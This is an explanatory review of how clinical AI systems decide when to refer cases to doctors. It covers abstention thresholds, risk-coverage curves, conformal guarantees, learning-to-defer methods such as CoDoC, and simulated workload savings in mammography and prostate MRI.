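A clinic that can't say how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than a referral usually does know how many cases its doctors can read. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this setting, in which the system may abstain without penalty on up to a fixed share of cases. If doctors can read 200 of every 1,000 cases, the developers set the threshold at the uncertainty score that 20% of a set of past cases exceeded. A clinic can also fix a target error rate, such as 5%, for the cases the AI doesn't refer, and refer as few cases as possible while meeting it.

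These methods are closely related to the cost rule. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best solution for all three has the same form if the true probabilities are known. The system ranks cases by the expected cost of its best answer, keeps those below a threshold and refers those above it, with only the position of the threshold differing between methods.

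A capacity limit therefore implies a cost of referral, even if nobody has stated one. If the last case the doctors have time for in a day has an expected cost of 0.3 when left to the system, the clinic is behaving as if a referral cost 0.3. When one of the doctors goes on leave, the implied cost goes up, although the patients haven't changed. A run of hard cases leads to more errors by the system if the referral rate is fixed, and to more work for the doctors if the threshold is fixed.

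Doctors can give referred cases more than one reading. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) assumed a fixed amount of doctors' effort for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy from photographs. They used the effort saved on photographs that the algorithm decided alone to get extra opinions on the rest. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone, about 4% for the algorithm alone, and about 3.5% for the best split between them. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so doctors' time would have been wasted on those. These results came from grades that doctors had already given, not from a working clinic.

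### The risk-coverage curve

To compare possible thresholds, developers plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate among the cases the system keeps (retained error) against the share of cases it keeps (coverage). At 100% coverage, retained error is the model's ordinary error rate. As the system refers its first cases, the curve drops steeply if the uncertainty score ranks errors well, and stays flat if the score is no better than random. Developers can use the curve to find the threshold that keeps referrals within clinicians' capacity, or the one that meets a target for retained error.

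Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured such curves for everyday photographs. Some points for a network that sorted small images into ten classes, such as cats and lorries, were:

| Share of images kept | Error on kept images |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5% |
| 96% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 85% | 1.5% |
| 79% | 0.9% |

Referring a fifth of medical images can still leave most of the errors undetected. In *RetinaGuard*, Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026) tested referral on 640 retinal photographs that could show any of 24 diseases. They counted a decision as unsafe if the network was wrong about whether the eye was normal or missed any disease that was present. By this strict standard, 229 decisions (36%) were unsafe. Referring 20% of the photographs at random would catch about 46 of these, while the simplest confidence score caught 68 and a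 predictor that combined several kinds of evidence caught 82. Among the photographs not referred, 31% of decisions were still unsafe with the simple score and 29% with the combined predictor. Referring 30% lowered these figures to 29% and 25%. For most referral rates, the study was too small to establish that the combined predictor was better than the simple score.

Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it. Franc and colleagues point out that this area is the average retained error if coverage were chosen at random. A clinic runs at one referral rate, or within a narrow range, so Konuk and colleagues recommend measuring only the part of the curve it could use in practice.

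Where the curve is steep, referring more cases is a good use of doctors' time, because a few more referrals remove many errors from the retained cases. The curve doesn't show what happens to the referred cases.

### Guarantees for new patients

A threshold that gave an error rate of 5% among the past cases the AI did not refer may give 7% among new ones. Some of the difference is chance. The error rate on past cases also tends to be too low, because developers choose the most permissive threshold that met the target, and some thresholds met it by luck.

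Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for both. It starts with labelled cases that the developers kept out of training, sorted by confidence. The algorithm tries a threshold in the middle, counts the errors among the cases above it, and computes the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. If that rate is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. It halves the range each time, so 5,000 cases take about 13 tries. To correct for the repeated tries, it divides the permitted chance of failure among them. In the experiment on small photographs, with a target of 1% and a permitted chance of failure of 0.1%, the network classified 79% of new images itself and got 0.92% of those wrong.

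Conformal risk control, which extends the conformal methods that produce sets of diagnoses, makes a weaker promise. Sulman and colleagues applied it to retinal photographs. They looked for the most permissive threshold that satisfied

n/(n + 1) × L + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled cases, α is the target, and L is the share of those cases that the system both kept and got wrong. With 384 labelled photographs and a target of 5%, the system could keep at most 18 with unsafe decisions.

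This guarantee holds only on average, in two senses. First, the average is over many possible sets of labelled cases, but a clinic has only one set. When Sulman and colleagues randomly divided their data many times, the unsafe share averaged 4.9%, but it was above 6.9% in a tenth of the divisions.

Second, as with conformal sets, the target is a share of all photographs, including those the system refers. On the main test set, the system kept 37.7% of photographs, and kept photographs with unsafe decisions made up 5.5% of the total. Retained error, the share of kept photographs with unsafe decisions, was therefore about 15%. Sulman and colleagues also calculated a guarantee for retained error, but with 90% confidence they could guarantee only that it was below 20%, with the system keeping 45% of photographs.

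Like other conformal methods, this one assumes that new patients resemble the labelled ones. On photographs from another population, Sulman and colleagues' system referred 87% of cases but still exceeded the 5% target. More than half of the decisions it made itself were unsafe, although errors in that dataset's labels probably account for some of them.

A threshold that meets its error target on average can still miss it in a subgroup. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) examines a system that judges from video of gallbladder surgery whether the surgeon has exposed the anatomy clearly enough to cut safely. The researchers calibrated the system for a false confirmation rate of 10%. The overall rate was almost exactly that, but the rate on videos that experts disagreed about was 17% to 21%. A guarantee with higher confidence hardly helped, because it still applied to the average. When the researchers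 added a separate limit for disputed videos, one version of the system confirmed only 11% of good views in time, down from 33%.

A stronger guarantee can cause many more false alarms, even without hard subgroups. Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *OraRefer*, tested a system that looks for oral cancer and its precursors in smartphone photographs from 714 patients, 381 of whom had one or the other. They wanted it to identify at least 90% of the sick patients. With 61 sick patients for calibration, a threshold that meets this target on average can leave 5 of them below it, while one that meets it with 95% confidence can leave only 2. On held-out patients, the first threshold had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 79.3%, and the second had 95.0% and 61.0%. The extra confidence therefore found about 17 more sick patients but added about 61 false alarms.

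Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a two-sided version, in which conformal sets divide patients into three groups. The system classified 29% of patients as positive, sent 32% to routine care and left 39% for a clinician to review. It sent about 5% of the sick patients to routine care, the rate the researchers had designed for. More than half the patients in this hospital dataset were sick, so the proportions would be very different in screening.

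### The rule of three

The strength of a guarantee about misses depends on how many sick patients were in the test, and in screening there are few. If a system's true miss rate, the share of cancers it wrongly clears, is q, its chance of getting through n confirmed cancers without a miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls below 5% only when q is above roughly 3/n, so after 100 cancers without a miss, a miss rate of 3% is still plausible.

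Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and apply it when n is above 30.

Mukherjee and colleagues note that, under the exact calculation, developers must test a system on at least 29 sick patients, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of such patients. To show that it finds at least 99%, they need 299 sick patients, again with no misses. At PRAIM's cancer rate, they would have to screen about 48,000 women to include 299 with cancer, and more if the system missed even one.

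The result depends on which patients are counted in n. Suppose a system is tested on 10,000 women, 62 of whom have cancer, and it clears 5,000 women, none of whom has cancer. The rule of three gives a cancer rate of at most 3 in 5,000 (0.06%) among the cleared women, but a miss rate of up to 3 in 62 (about 5%) among the women with cancer. The first figure sounds much safer, although both limits correspond to three missed cancers.

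The same gap can appear in real data. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes a system for intensive care alarms about a dangerous heart rhythm. The system silences alarms it judges false, keeps those it judges real, and leaves the rest for review. Its guarantee limits the share of silenced alarms that were real. Across 15 runs, the system silenced 105 of 4,323 real alarms (2.4%) with a limit of 5%, and 690 (16%) with a limit of 10%. Doubling the limit silenced more than six times as many real alarms, partly because the system silenced far more alarms in total. The 2.4% also understates the share of real alarms lost when the system silences any, because in 4 of the runs no threshold met the stricter guarantee and the system silenced nothing.

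Searching for the best threshold also requires more data, because the more candidates are tried, the more likely it is that one looks safe by luck. Syed and Yasaei's system combined two thresholds, and they tested 885 pairs. If they had chosen one pair in advance, 59 silenced alarms with no real ones among them would have been enough to support a 5% limit. The standard correction for testing 885 pairs raises that to 191. When they selected thresholds on one part of the data and checked them on another, the full set of pairs met the 5% guarantee in only 1 of 15 runs. Choosing a smaller set of candidates beforehand, on separate data, raised this to 8 of 15.

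### Retained error and team error

Any of these methods can produce a threshold that lowers retained error but not team error. For example, a model working alone might make 100 errors on 1,000 cases. If the developers set a threshold that refers 200 cases, including 60 of the errors, the model makes 40 errors on the 800 cases it keeps. Retained error therefore halves, from 10% to 5%.

The value of referral depends on how often clinicians err on the referred cases. The model makes 40 errors on the cases it retains, a rate of 5%, however the clinicians perform. If clinicians err on 10% of the 200 referred cases, they add 20 errors, and the team makes 60. If they err on 30%, they add 60, and the team makes 100, as many as the model made alone. At 40%, the team makes 120.

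The model would have been wrong on 60 of the 200 referred cases, or 30%, and that is the rate the clinicians have to beat. In general, referral reduces team error only if clinicians err less often than the model would have on the referred cases. The change in team error is

referral rate × (clinicians' error on referred cases − model's error on referred cases)

Average error rates are a poor guide to whether a clinic meets this condition. The model's error rate on referred cases should be far above its average, since the uncertainty score is meant to pick out the cases it is likely to get wrong. But clinicians tend to find the same cases hard. In Konuk and colleagues' study of ovarian tumours, the doctors also made more errors on images that the model was uncertain about, though they did better than the model on the most uncertain ones. Consulting a clinician on these cases can therefore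 be worthwhile even if the clinician is worse than the model overall, and may add little even if the clinician is better overall, if both struggle with the same images.

The condition also applies to each extra batch of referrals. Suppose the clinicians err on 10% of the first 200 cases, and the developers then refer another 100. The model would have been wrong on 10 of these, and the clinicians are wrong on 15. Retained error falls again, to 4.3%, but the team's errors rise from 60 to 65. The best threshold is the point where the next case would be no safer with a clinician than with the model. If clinicians' time is also taken into account, the best point comes earlier, when the benefit of the next referral no longer justifies the time it takes.

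Some measures of uncertainty lead to bad thresholds for a different reason. Mobiny and colleagues suggested metrics that could help developers set a threshold, including the share of cases that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. This metric gives a needless referral the same weight as an uncaught error. In the 1,000-case example, the share is 90% with no referral and 82% with 200 cases referred, so a developer who maximised it would refer nobody, even if referral to clinicians would cut the team's errors from 100 to 60.

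No referral rate is right for every model, even with the same doctors. Konuk and colleagues combined the errors of model and doctors, and found that one network for ovarian tumours did best when it referred 40% of cases and another when it referred 5%. These figures come from test cases with known diagnoses and recorded assessments by doctors, which most clinics don't have when they choose a threshold. For hospitals and ultrasound machines that were new to the model, the best balance left more cases to the doctors, so a clinic that copied its threshold from elsewhere would probably refer too few.

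## Should the rule depend on which clinician receives the case?

A threshold on the model's uncertainty score doesn't account for how well clinicians do on the cases they receive. Suppose a chest X-ray model is 70% sure of its answer on each of 100 possible rib fractures and 80% sure on each of 100 possible pneumonias. If its probabilities are well calibrated, it makes about 50 errors alone. Radiologists have time to read 100 of these X-rays, and they would be right about 60% of the fractures and 95% of the pneumonias. A rule based only on the model's confidence would refer the fractures, and the team would make about 60 errors. Referring the pneumonias instead would reduce that to about 35.

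A better rule compares the model's chance of being right with the clinician's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the team makes the fewest errors if the system refers a case whenever the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the model. If clinicians' time is short, the system should start with the cases where their advantage over the model is largest. If clinicians' accuracy were the same on every case, the comparison would reduce to a threshold on the model's confidence, as in Chow's rule.

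The clinician may also have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history. The system then has to predict when that information will make a difference, without having access to it.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer, which trains the referral rule on the errors of both the model and the clinician. They aimed for fairness as well as accuracy, because the person who receives a referral can also be biased.

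The training data contain an image, the true diagnosis and a clinician's answer for each past case. The system has a classifier, which makes the diagnosis, and a router (papers call it a rejector), which decides whose answer counts. Mozannar and Sontag write the objective as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the image, y the true diagnosis, h(x) the model's answer and m the clinician's. r(x) is 1 if the router refers the case and 0 if it doesn't. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The expression is therefore the team error.

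Networks learn by small adjustments, and most small adjustments change nobody's answer, so the error count gives the training procedure nothing to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth loss that treats referral as one more possible diagnosis. A network for a yes-or-no question then has three outputs ("disease", "no disease" and "refer"), whose shares add up to 100%. The loss for each training case is

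−log(share of the true diagnosis) − 1{m = y} × log(share of "refer")

Training raises the share of the true diagnosis in every case, but raises the share of "refer" only when the clinician was right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, "refer" gets the largest share when the clinician is more likely than the model to be right.

For example, suppose 70% of a group of similar patients have the disease. If the clinician diagnoses 85% of them correctly, the shares are 38% for "disease", 16% for "no disease" and 46% for "refer", so the system refers them. If the clinician diagnoses only 50% correctly, the shares are 47%, 20% and 33%, so the system answers "disease" itself.

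### Training together or in two stages

Developers can train the classifier and the router together, or finish the classifier first and then train only the router. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the second approach fails. The patients fall into two groups, and the clinician diagnoses everyone in the larger group correctly. The classifier can only separate sick from healthy with a straight line. Training it alone fits one line to both groups, and that line doesn't separate sick from healthy in either. Training it with the router lets the line fit the smaller group, because the larger group can go to the clinician.

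The advantage of joint training shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible and the data more plentiful, and in the limit both approaches lead to the same rule. A jointly trained classifier that has not learned to diagnose some patients, because a particular clinician diagnoses them well, will do badly if that clinician leaves.

Hospitals often have to use two-stage training because regulatory or commercial restrictions prevent them from retraining the diagnostic models they buy. Mozannar and Sontag tested joint training on chest X-rays, but with synthetic experts, so the test can't show whether real radiologists' errors follow patterns that a router could learn.

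### CoDoC

The best-known system for fixed models is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from Google and DeepMind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. For each past patient, CoDoC learns from the diagnostic AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis. It does not use the images. Data from a few hundred patients are typically enough, according to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023).

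For each possible score, CoDoC estimates how often clinicians and the AI were right about past patients with roughly that score. It does this separately for sick and healthy patients, and the developers choose how much weight each group gets. CoDoC combines these estimates into an "advantage function" and refers patients whose scores give clinicians the advantage. In the simplest case, those scores form a band in the middle of the range, as in the system by Leibig and colleagues.

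Leibig's team searched for the two thresholds that worked best on past cases. When there are few past cases, many pairs of thresholds do equally well, with no good way to choose between them. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which usually leaves one answer. The two methods gave nearly identical results with large datasets, but CoDoC did better when it had fewer than about 1,000 cases to learn from.

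The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the British screening programme, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, referring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
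| CoDoC, referring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

With double reading for the referred women, CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading for everyone, with a third of the readings. It would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48. Dvijotham and colleagues put the reduction in false alarms at 25%, although the specificities in the table give about 20%. They also describe the version with one reader as more accurate than double reading. That version raised fewer false alarms but found a smaller share of the cancers.

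The researchers trained CoDoC on pooled answers from a group of readers, so they also tested it with readers whose answers were not in the training data. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every one of these readers, with average gains of 5.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. This suggests that a screening programme may not need a separate rule for each radiologist, though separate rules might have improved the results further. CoDoC also referred more women over 70, for whom the AI was less reliable than the reader, although age was not one of its inputs.

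In a New York dataset with a different AI, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. It did so with about half the readings. The test set contained only about 30 cancers.

The tuberculosis results were mixed. Dvijotham's team used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at screening centres in Dhaka, each read by radiologists and by five commercial AI systems. The X-ray result determines who gets a laboratory test for the disease. For three of the AI systems, referral raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and radiologists had to read roughly one X-ray in three or four. For the other two, which were the most accurate, referral brought no significant improvement.

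To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten separate bands of scores. Even with that unfair advantage, it could barely improve on the AI alone. This limit applies only to rules based only on the score. CoDoC makes the same decision for any two patients with the same score, even if one X-ray is easy for a radiologist and the other is hard. A router that used the images might still find cases worth referring.

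All the CoDoC results are calculations from readings clinicians had already made, which is why Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work theoretical. Like most simulations of referral, these calculations assume that clinicians read referred cases as they would without AI.

### A third option for chest X-rays

Seeing the AI's answer can help a radiologist diagnose one condition and mislead them about another. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) therefore gives the router three options: accept the AI's answer, ask a radiologist who can't see it, or ask a radiologist who can.

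They used a public set of 324 chest X-rays that real radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI gave answers on 14 conditions, and the router decided separately for each condition on each X-ray. The AI was fixed, so this was two-stage training.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who see the AI's answer | 92.3% |
| Classic learning to defer (two options) | 92.0% |
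| Learning to defer with three options | 97.5% |

The router with three options sent 38.2% of decisions to radiologists. If these results hold up, the team made less than a third as many errors as radiologists who had AI help on every case. Sun and colleagues report only overall accuracy for these comparisons, so it isn't clear whether the gain came from fewer misses or fewer false alarms.

The router reached 97.5% accuracy when its only input was the condition in question, and adding the AI's output did not improve this. Adding general image features lowered accuracy to about 93% or 94%, probably because they aren't specific to any condition. A simple network also did better than one trained with a formal learning-to-defer loss, which reached 94.4% at best.

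A router that uses only the condition makes the same choice for that condition on every X-ray. It might always leave fractures to the AI, for example, and always send another condition to a radiologist. Because some conditions would always go to a radiologist, a radiologist would still have to open all 324 X-rays. The 38.2% is a share of the questions, so radiologists could save much less time than a reader might infer from it.

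The fixed list's result also suggests that classic learning to defer could have done better. The best option must vary a lot between conditions for the list to reach 97.5% when each option averages about 92%. Sun and colleagues found that the AI beat unaided radiologists on some conditions but not others. A list that chose the better of those two for each condition should have beaten both, but the classic router only matched the AI. The researchers suspect that the router overfitted, meaning it learned accidental patterns in a small dataset. If so, the 5.5-percentage-point gap between the two routers overstates the benefit of adding the third option.

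A hospital can't use this study to decide which radiologist should get a case. Up to ten radiologists read each X-ray, in varying combinations, and none read enough X-rays to train a router specific to that radiologist. Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into a single opinion for each condition and X-ray. Pooling averages out some individual errors, but a hospital would usually send a referred case to one person.

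They repeated the experiment on two larger datasets. The datasets had real readings by unaided radiologists, but the researchers simulated both the AI and the radiologists with AI help. Three options again did better than two, with 98.8% against 95.0% on one dataset and 96.9% against 95.3% on the other. These gains are hard to explain because the simulated radiologists with AI help were usually less accurate than the better of the AI and the unaided radiologists, so the router should seldom have had a reason to choose them.

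### Sharing cases among several clinicians

A router that can choose between clinicians tends to overload the best one. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) shows this with images of colon tissue labelled by three real pathologists. This study predates the one that Sun and colleagues call the first test of learning to defer on medical images with real readings. The AI kept about a quarter of the images in both versions below.

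| Who decides | Accuracy alone | Share of images, no limits | Share of images, equal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | 91% | 17% | 26% |
| Pathologist 2 | 87% | 12% | 23% |
| Pathologist 3 | 99% | 46% | 26% |
| AI | 82% | 25% | 24% |

Equal workload limits lowered the team's accuracy from 97.42% to 96.35%. Nguyen and colleagues consider this a small loss, but it means about 40% more errors. However, the higher figure holds only if the third pathologist stays 99% accurate with nearly twice the work. The researchers cite a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. They also think it unfair to give the most accurate doctors more work for the same pay.

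Their method, developed at the universities of Surrey and Monash, applies the limits during training. It first estimates how suitable each pathologist and the AI would be for each training image. It then changes these estimates as little as possible to bring every pathologist's and the AI's average share of cases within the chosen limits, and trains the router to reproduce the adjusted choices. It repeats these steps throughout training. The router can then decide about each new case as it arrives. The usual alternative ranks a whole batch of cases and refers the top ones, which is impractical when patients come one at a time.

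Nguyen's team also tried adding a penalty to the loss when the AI's share of cases missed its target. In one test with a target of 20%, a weak penalty left the AI with no cases and a strong one gave it all of them. The team could not find a setting in between that worked.

Limits on workload can improve accuracy. In a set of mouse bone images with eight annotators, the router without limits sent more images to whoever had done best on the training images. That person did less well on new images, so spreading the work gave better results.

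The standard form of learning to defer needs every clinician to label every training image, which is expensive. Nguyen and colleagues' method fills in missing labels with estimates of what each clinician would have answered. In a test with two of the pathologists, removing 70% of their labels reduced accuracy, averaged over all referral rates, only from 89.5% to 88.4%.

Hospital staff also change, so a router may have to refer cases to clinicians whose answers it never trained on. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) does not require clinicians to label the training images. It uses a small set of cases to estimate a new clinician's accuracy on each diagnosis. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) trains no router and instead uses conformal prediction to choose among experts.

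Adjusting to a new clinician doesn't always help. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on colon tissue images with simulated experts. The expert-agnostic method averaged 82.4% accuracy, slightly below the 83.2% for ordinary learning to defer.

### Clinicians who tire

A clinician's reliability can vary with the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A router trained on average accuracy would route cases the same way at both times.

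Zhang and colleagues give the router a count of the cases the clinician has already read in the session. Each referral adds one to the count and affects how well the clinician performs on later cases. The router trains on simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images and learns to get as many correct answers as possible while keeping the number of referrals within a fixed range. It can therefore leave a moderately hard case to the AI early in the session so that the clinician is less tired for harder ones.

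The clinicians in these sessions were simulated, and their accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up, then fell along an S-shaped curve. The most detailed tests used everyday photographs. When the simulated person tired quickly, the fatigue-aware router averaged 72.4% accuracy across referral rates, compared with 67.4% for the best of the other methods. At a normal rate of tiring, the figures were 76.9% and 73.1%. When the person stayed accurate, they were 79.6% and 78.8%, and sharing the work had no clear benefit over giving it all to the person or the AI alone.

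The gain depends on how the simulation was set up. In the main experiment on everyday photographs, the AI was right 65% of the time, while the simulated people's accuracy eventually fell to between 40% and 50%, so a router that accounts for this decline has a lot to gain. On colon tissue, where the simulated decline was milder, the fatigue-aware router averaged 84.1%, less than a percentage point above ordinary learning to defer. Zhang's team also tried a decline measured in real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. Their router still performed better, but they applied this curve to simulated answers about colon tissue.

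The simulation leaves out some things that matter in a clinic. It assumes that every case tires the clinician equally, that nobody recovers during a session, and that errors are no more common on hard images than on easy ones. Referred cases are mostly hard, so real clinicians might tire faster than the simulated ones did.

Mou and colleagues train their router to learn how a clinician's accuracy changes over a session, without assuming a particular curve. The router also receives a record of whether the clinician was right about earlier referred cases. For their medical test, they used a large set of chest X-rays and simulated a radiologist who tired during each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. They based this pattern on a study of trainee radiologists but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart.

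They measured the chance that the team gives a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Ordinary learning to defer scored 0.792, and the version that tracks the clinician scored 0.836. With a pattern taken from emergency departments, the scores were 0.774 and 0.806. A simpler version, with a separate referral rule for each time of day and no record of past answers, did as well as the one that tracks the clinician (0.837 and 0.807).

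Mou and colleagues replayed real human answers only for everyday photographs, with 200 from each of three annotators. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer, though the smallest gain could have been chance. In the simulated version of this test, withholding the record of past answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of the session. The record helped more when the person departed from that pattern, but even when accuracy suddenly dropped by 15 points, the record added only about 0.6 points for the annotator whose accuracy varied most.

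A hospital would also struggle to keep such a record up to date. The system can check clinicians only on the cases it refers to them, so if it stops referring cases to someone who seems tired, it cannot detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that managers could use the record to monitor staff. In breast screening, a hospital could take years to learn that a radiologist had missed a cancer and add it to the record.

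## How much error does referral remove, and how much work does it save?

Referral removes many errors compared with an AI that decides every case, but few or none compared with the radiologists who do the work now. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the Dutch screening study by Verboom's team, reports that the AI alone would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find about as many cancers as two radiologists, who recalled 23.9. With referral, the figure was 23.7. Referral therefore cut false alarms from about 46 per 1,000 to about 17, roughly the same as with two radiologists. The benefit to a screening programme would be less work for radiologists.

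These figures come from a simulation that combines an AI's outputs with decisions radiologists made years earlier. The large studies in real care tested a different arrangement, in which a radiologist still read every mammogram.

### The Dutch simulation

Verboom's team used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, made at one screening unit in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The rule has one threshold for the malignancy score and one for the uncertainty score. The team used data from half of the women to look for the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women. They then tested the thresholds on the other half.

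They tried eight uncertainty scores, some based on Monte Carlo dropout and some on the AI's ordinary output. Only three let the AI take over a share of the examinations under those conditions. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region in the images. With that score, the combined system referred 61.9% of examinations and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for double reading. In the test half, the difference was about two cancers in 140. With so few cancers, the study could easily have missed a small drop in detection.

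Using the uncertainty score greatly reduced radiologists' workload. The team also tested a conventional rule that ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists the examinations with the highest malignancy scores. This rule had to refer 91.1% of examinations to match double reading.

AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance*, a news article, reports that the AI found fewer cancers overall than radiologists did. At the same specificity as double reading, it found 61.6% of cancers, compared with 69.2% for a single radiologist and 72.3% for double reading. But on the examinations it classified with certainty, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading. This difference was not statistically significant, but the group contained fewer than 80 cancers, so a real gap of a few percentage points is quite possible.

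Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes when the AI was uncertain. The published figures imply that double reading found only about 60% of the cancers in the uncertain group. Sending these examinations to radiologists was still the right choice, because the AI did even worse.

A referral system that only matches double reading will also miss as many cancers. The Dutch breast screening programme finds about 6,300 cancers a year, and another 2,200 are diagnosed within two years of a normal result (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*).

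The simulation assumes that radiologists would read the referred examinations as they did when those were mixed with all the others. That might not be true, because people find rare things harder to spot. Gommers quotes two visual search researchers on this: "If you don't find it often, you often don't find it". Cancer was about as common in the referred group as in the rest, so this effect should be small under the Dutch rule. But radiologists would still see a higher proportion of dense breasts and difficult images, and nobody knows how that would affect their accuracy.

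### The German simulation

Leibig and colleagues reported fewer errors as well as less work. Their main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites whose data were not used to train the AI. They set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers in a separate dataset scored above it, and the higher one so that 98% of normal examinations scored below it. The system can therefore be expected to clear about 3% of cancers automatically.

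At the new sites, the system correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations. It would have called roughly another 2% suspicious, leaving about 35% for the radiologist. Other pairs of thresholds gave different balances between work, misses and false alarms:

| Cancers above lower threshold / normals below higher threshold | Correctly cleared by the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, no AI | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
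| 95% / 99% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| 97% / 98% (main setting) | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 99% / 97% | 44.5% | 91.8% | 92.6% |

The main setting cut misses by about a fifth and false alarms by about a seventh. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, so the improvement came from using it only where it was confident. Sensitivity did not fall significantly in any subgroup the researchers examined, such as small tumours or particular makes of X-ray machine.

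However, the comparison was with one radiologist, and German programmes use two. The programme had found every cancer in the dataset, usually because at least one of the two readers had marked it as suspicious. The extra cancers that the AI caught were ones that one reader had missed and the other had found, so double reading would have caught them anyway. The study therefore can't show that referral finds more cancers than double reading does, and it provides no evidence about cancers that both readers missed.

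The workload figure needs a similar correction. If only one of the two readers uses the system, clearing 63% of that reader's examinations saves about 32% of all readings. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use it, which would double the saving. But then nobody would look at the cleared examinations, so no reader could catch a cancer the system had missed. They say that using the system for both readers needs a separate study with data on cancers that appear between screenings.

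The results also assume that radiologists accept every confident output, which those in PRAIM did not.

### Prostate scans

Savings were much smaller outside screening. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) used 1,612 MRI scans from two Dutch hospitals and one Norwegian one. The men had a suspected cancer or were already under surveillance, and about a quarter of the scans showed a clinically significant cancer. In breast screening, fewer than 1 in 100 women have cancer, so there are far more easy normal cases for an AI to take over.

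Fifteen networks assessed each scan, and the uncertainty score was the standard deviation of their predictions. The researchers let the AI decide the 10% of scans with the lowest uncertainty scores, then 20%, and so on, and used radiologists' original readings for the rest. At each step, they compared the combined sensitivity with that of radiologists reading every scan. They allowed specificity to fall by up to 10 percentage points, reasoning that a hospital short of radiologists might accept more biopsies in return for less reading.

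On those terms, the AI could handle 20% of scans at the first hospital and 10% at the second. At the third, no share passed the test. When the researchers allowed specificity to fall by only 5 points, the results were not statistically significant at any of the three.

A 10-point fall in specificity is a large loss. Radiologists at the first hospital had a specificity of 58%, so the rule would allow a fall to 48%. If specificity fell that far, the system would save 138 readings but raise about 51 more false alarms among the 514 scans without serious cancer. Many of those false alarms would lead to a biopsy.

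The researchers call their method "rule out", but at the first hospital the AI was often confident that a scan showed something suspicious. Radiologists had given 77% of the scans it took over a score of at least 3 on the five-point scale for prostate MRI, the level that led to a biopsy. At the Norwegian hospital, 15% of the scans it took over had scored that high.

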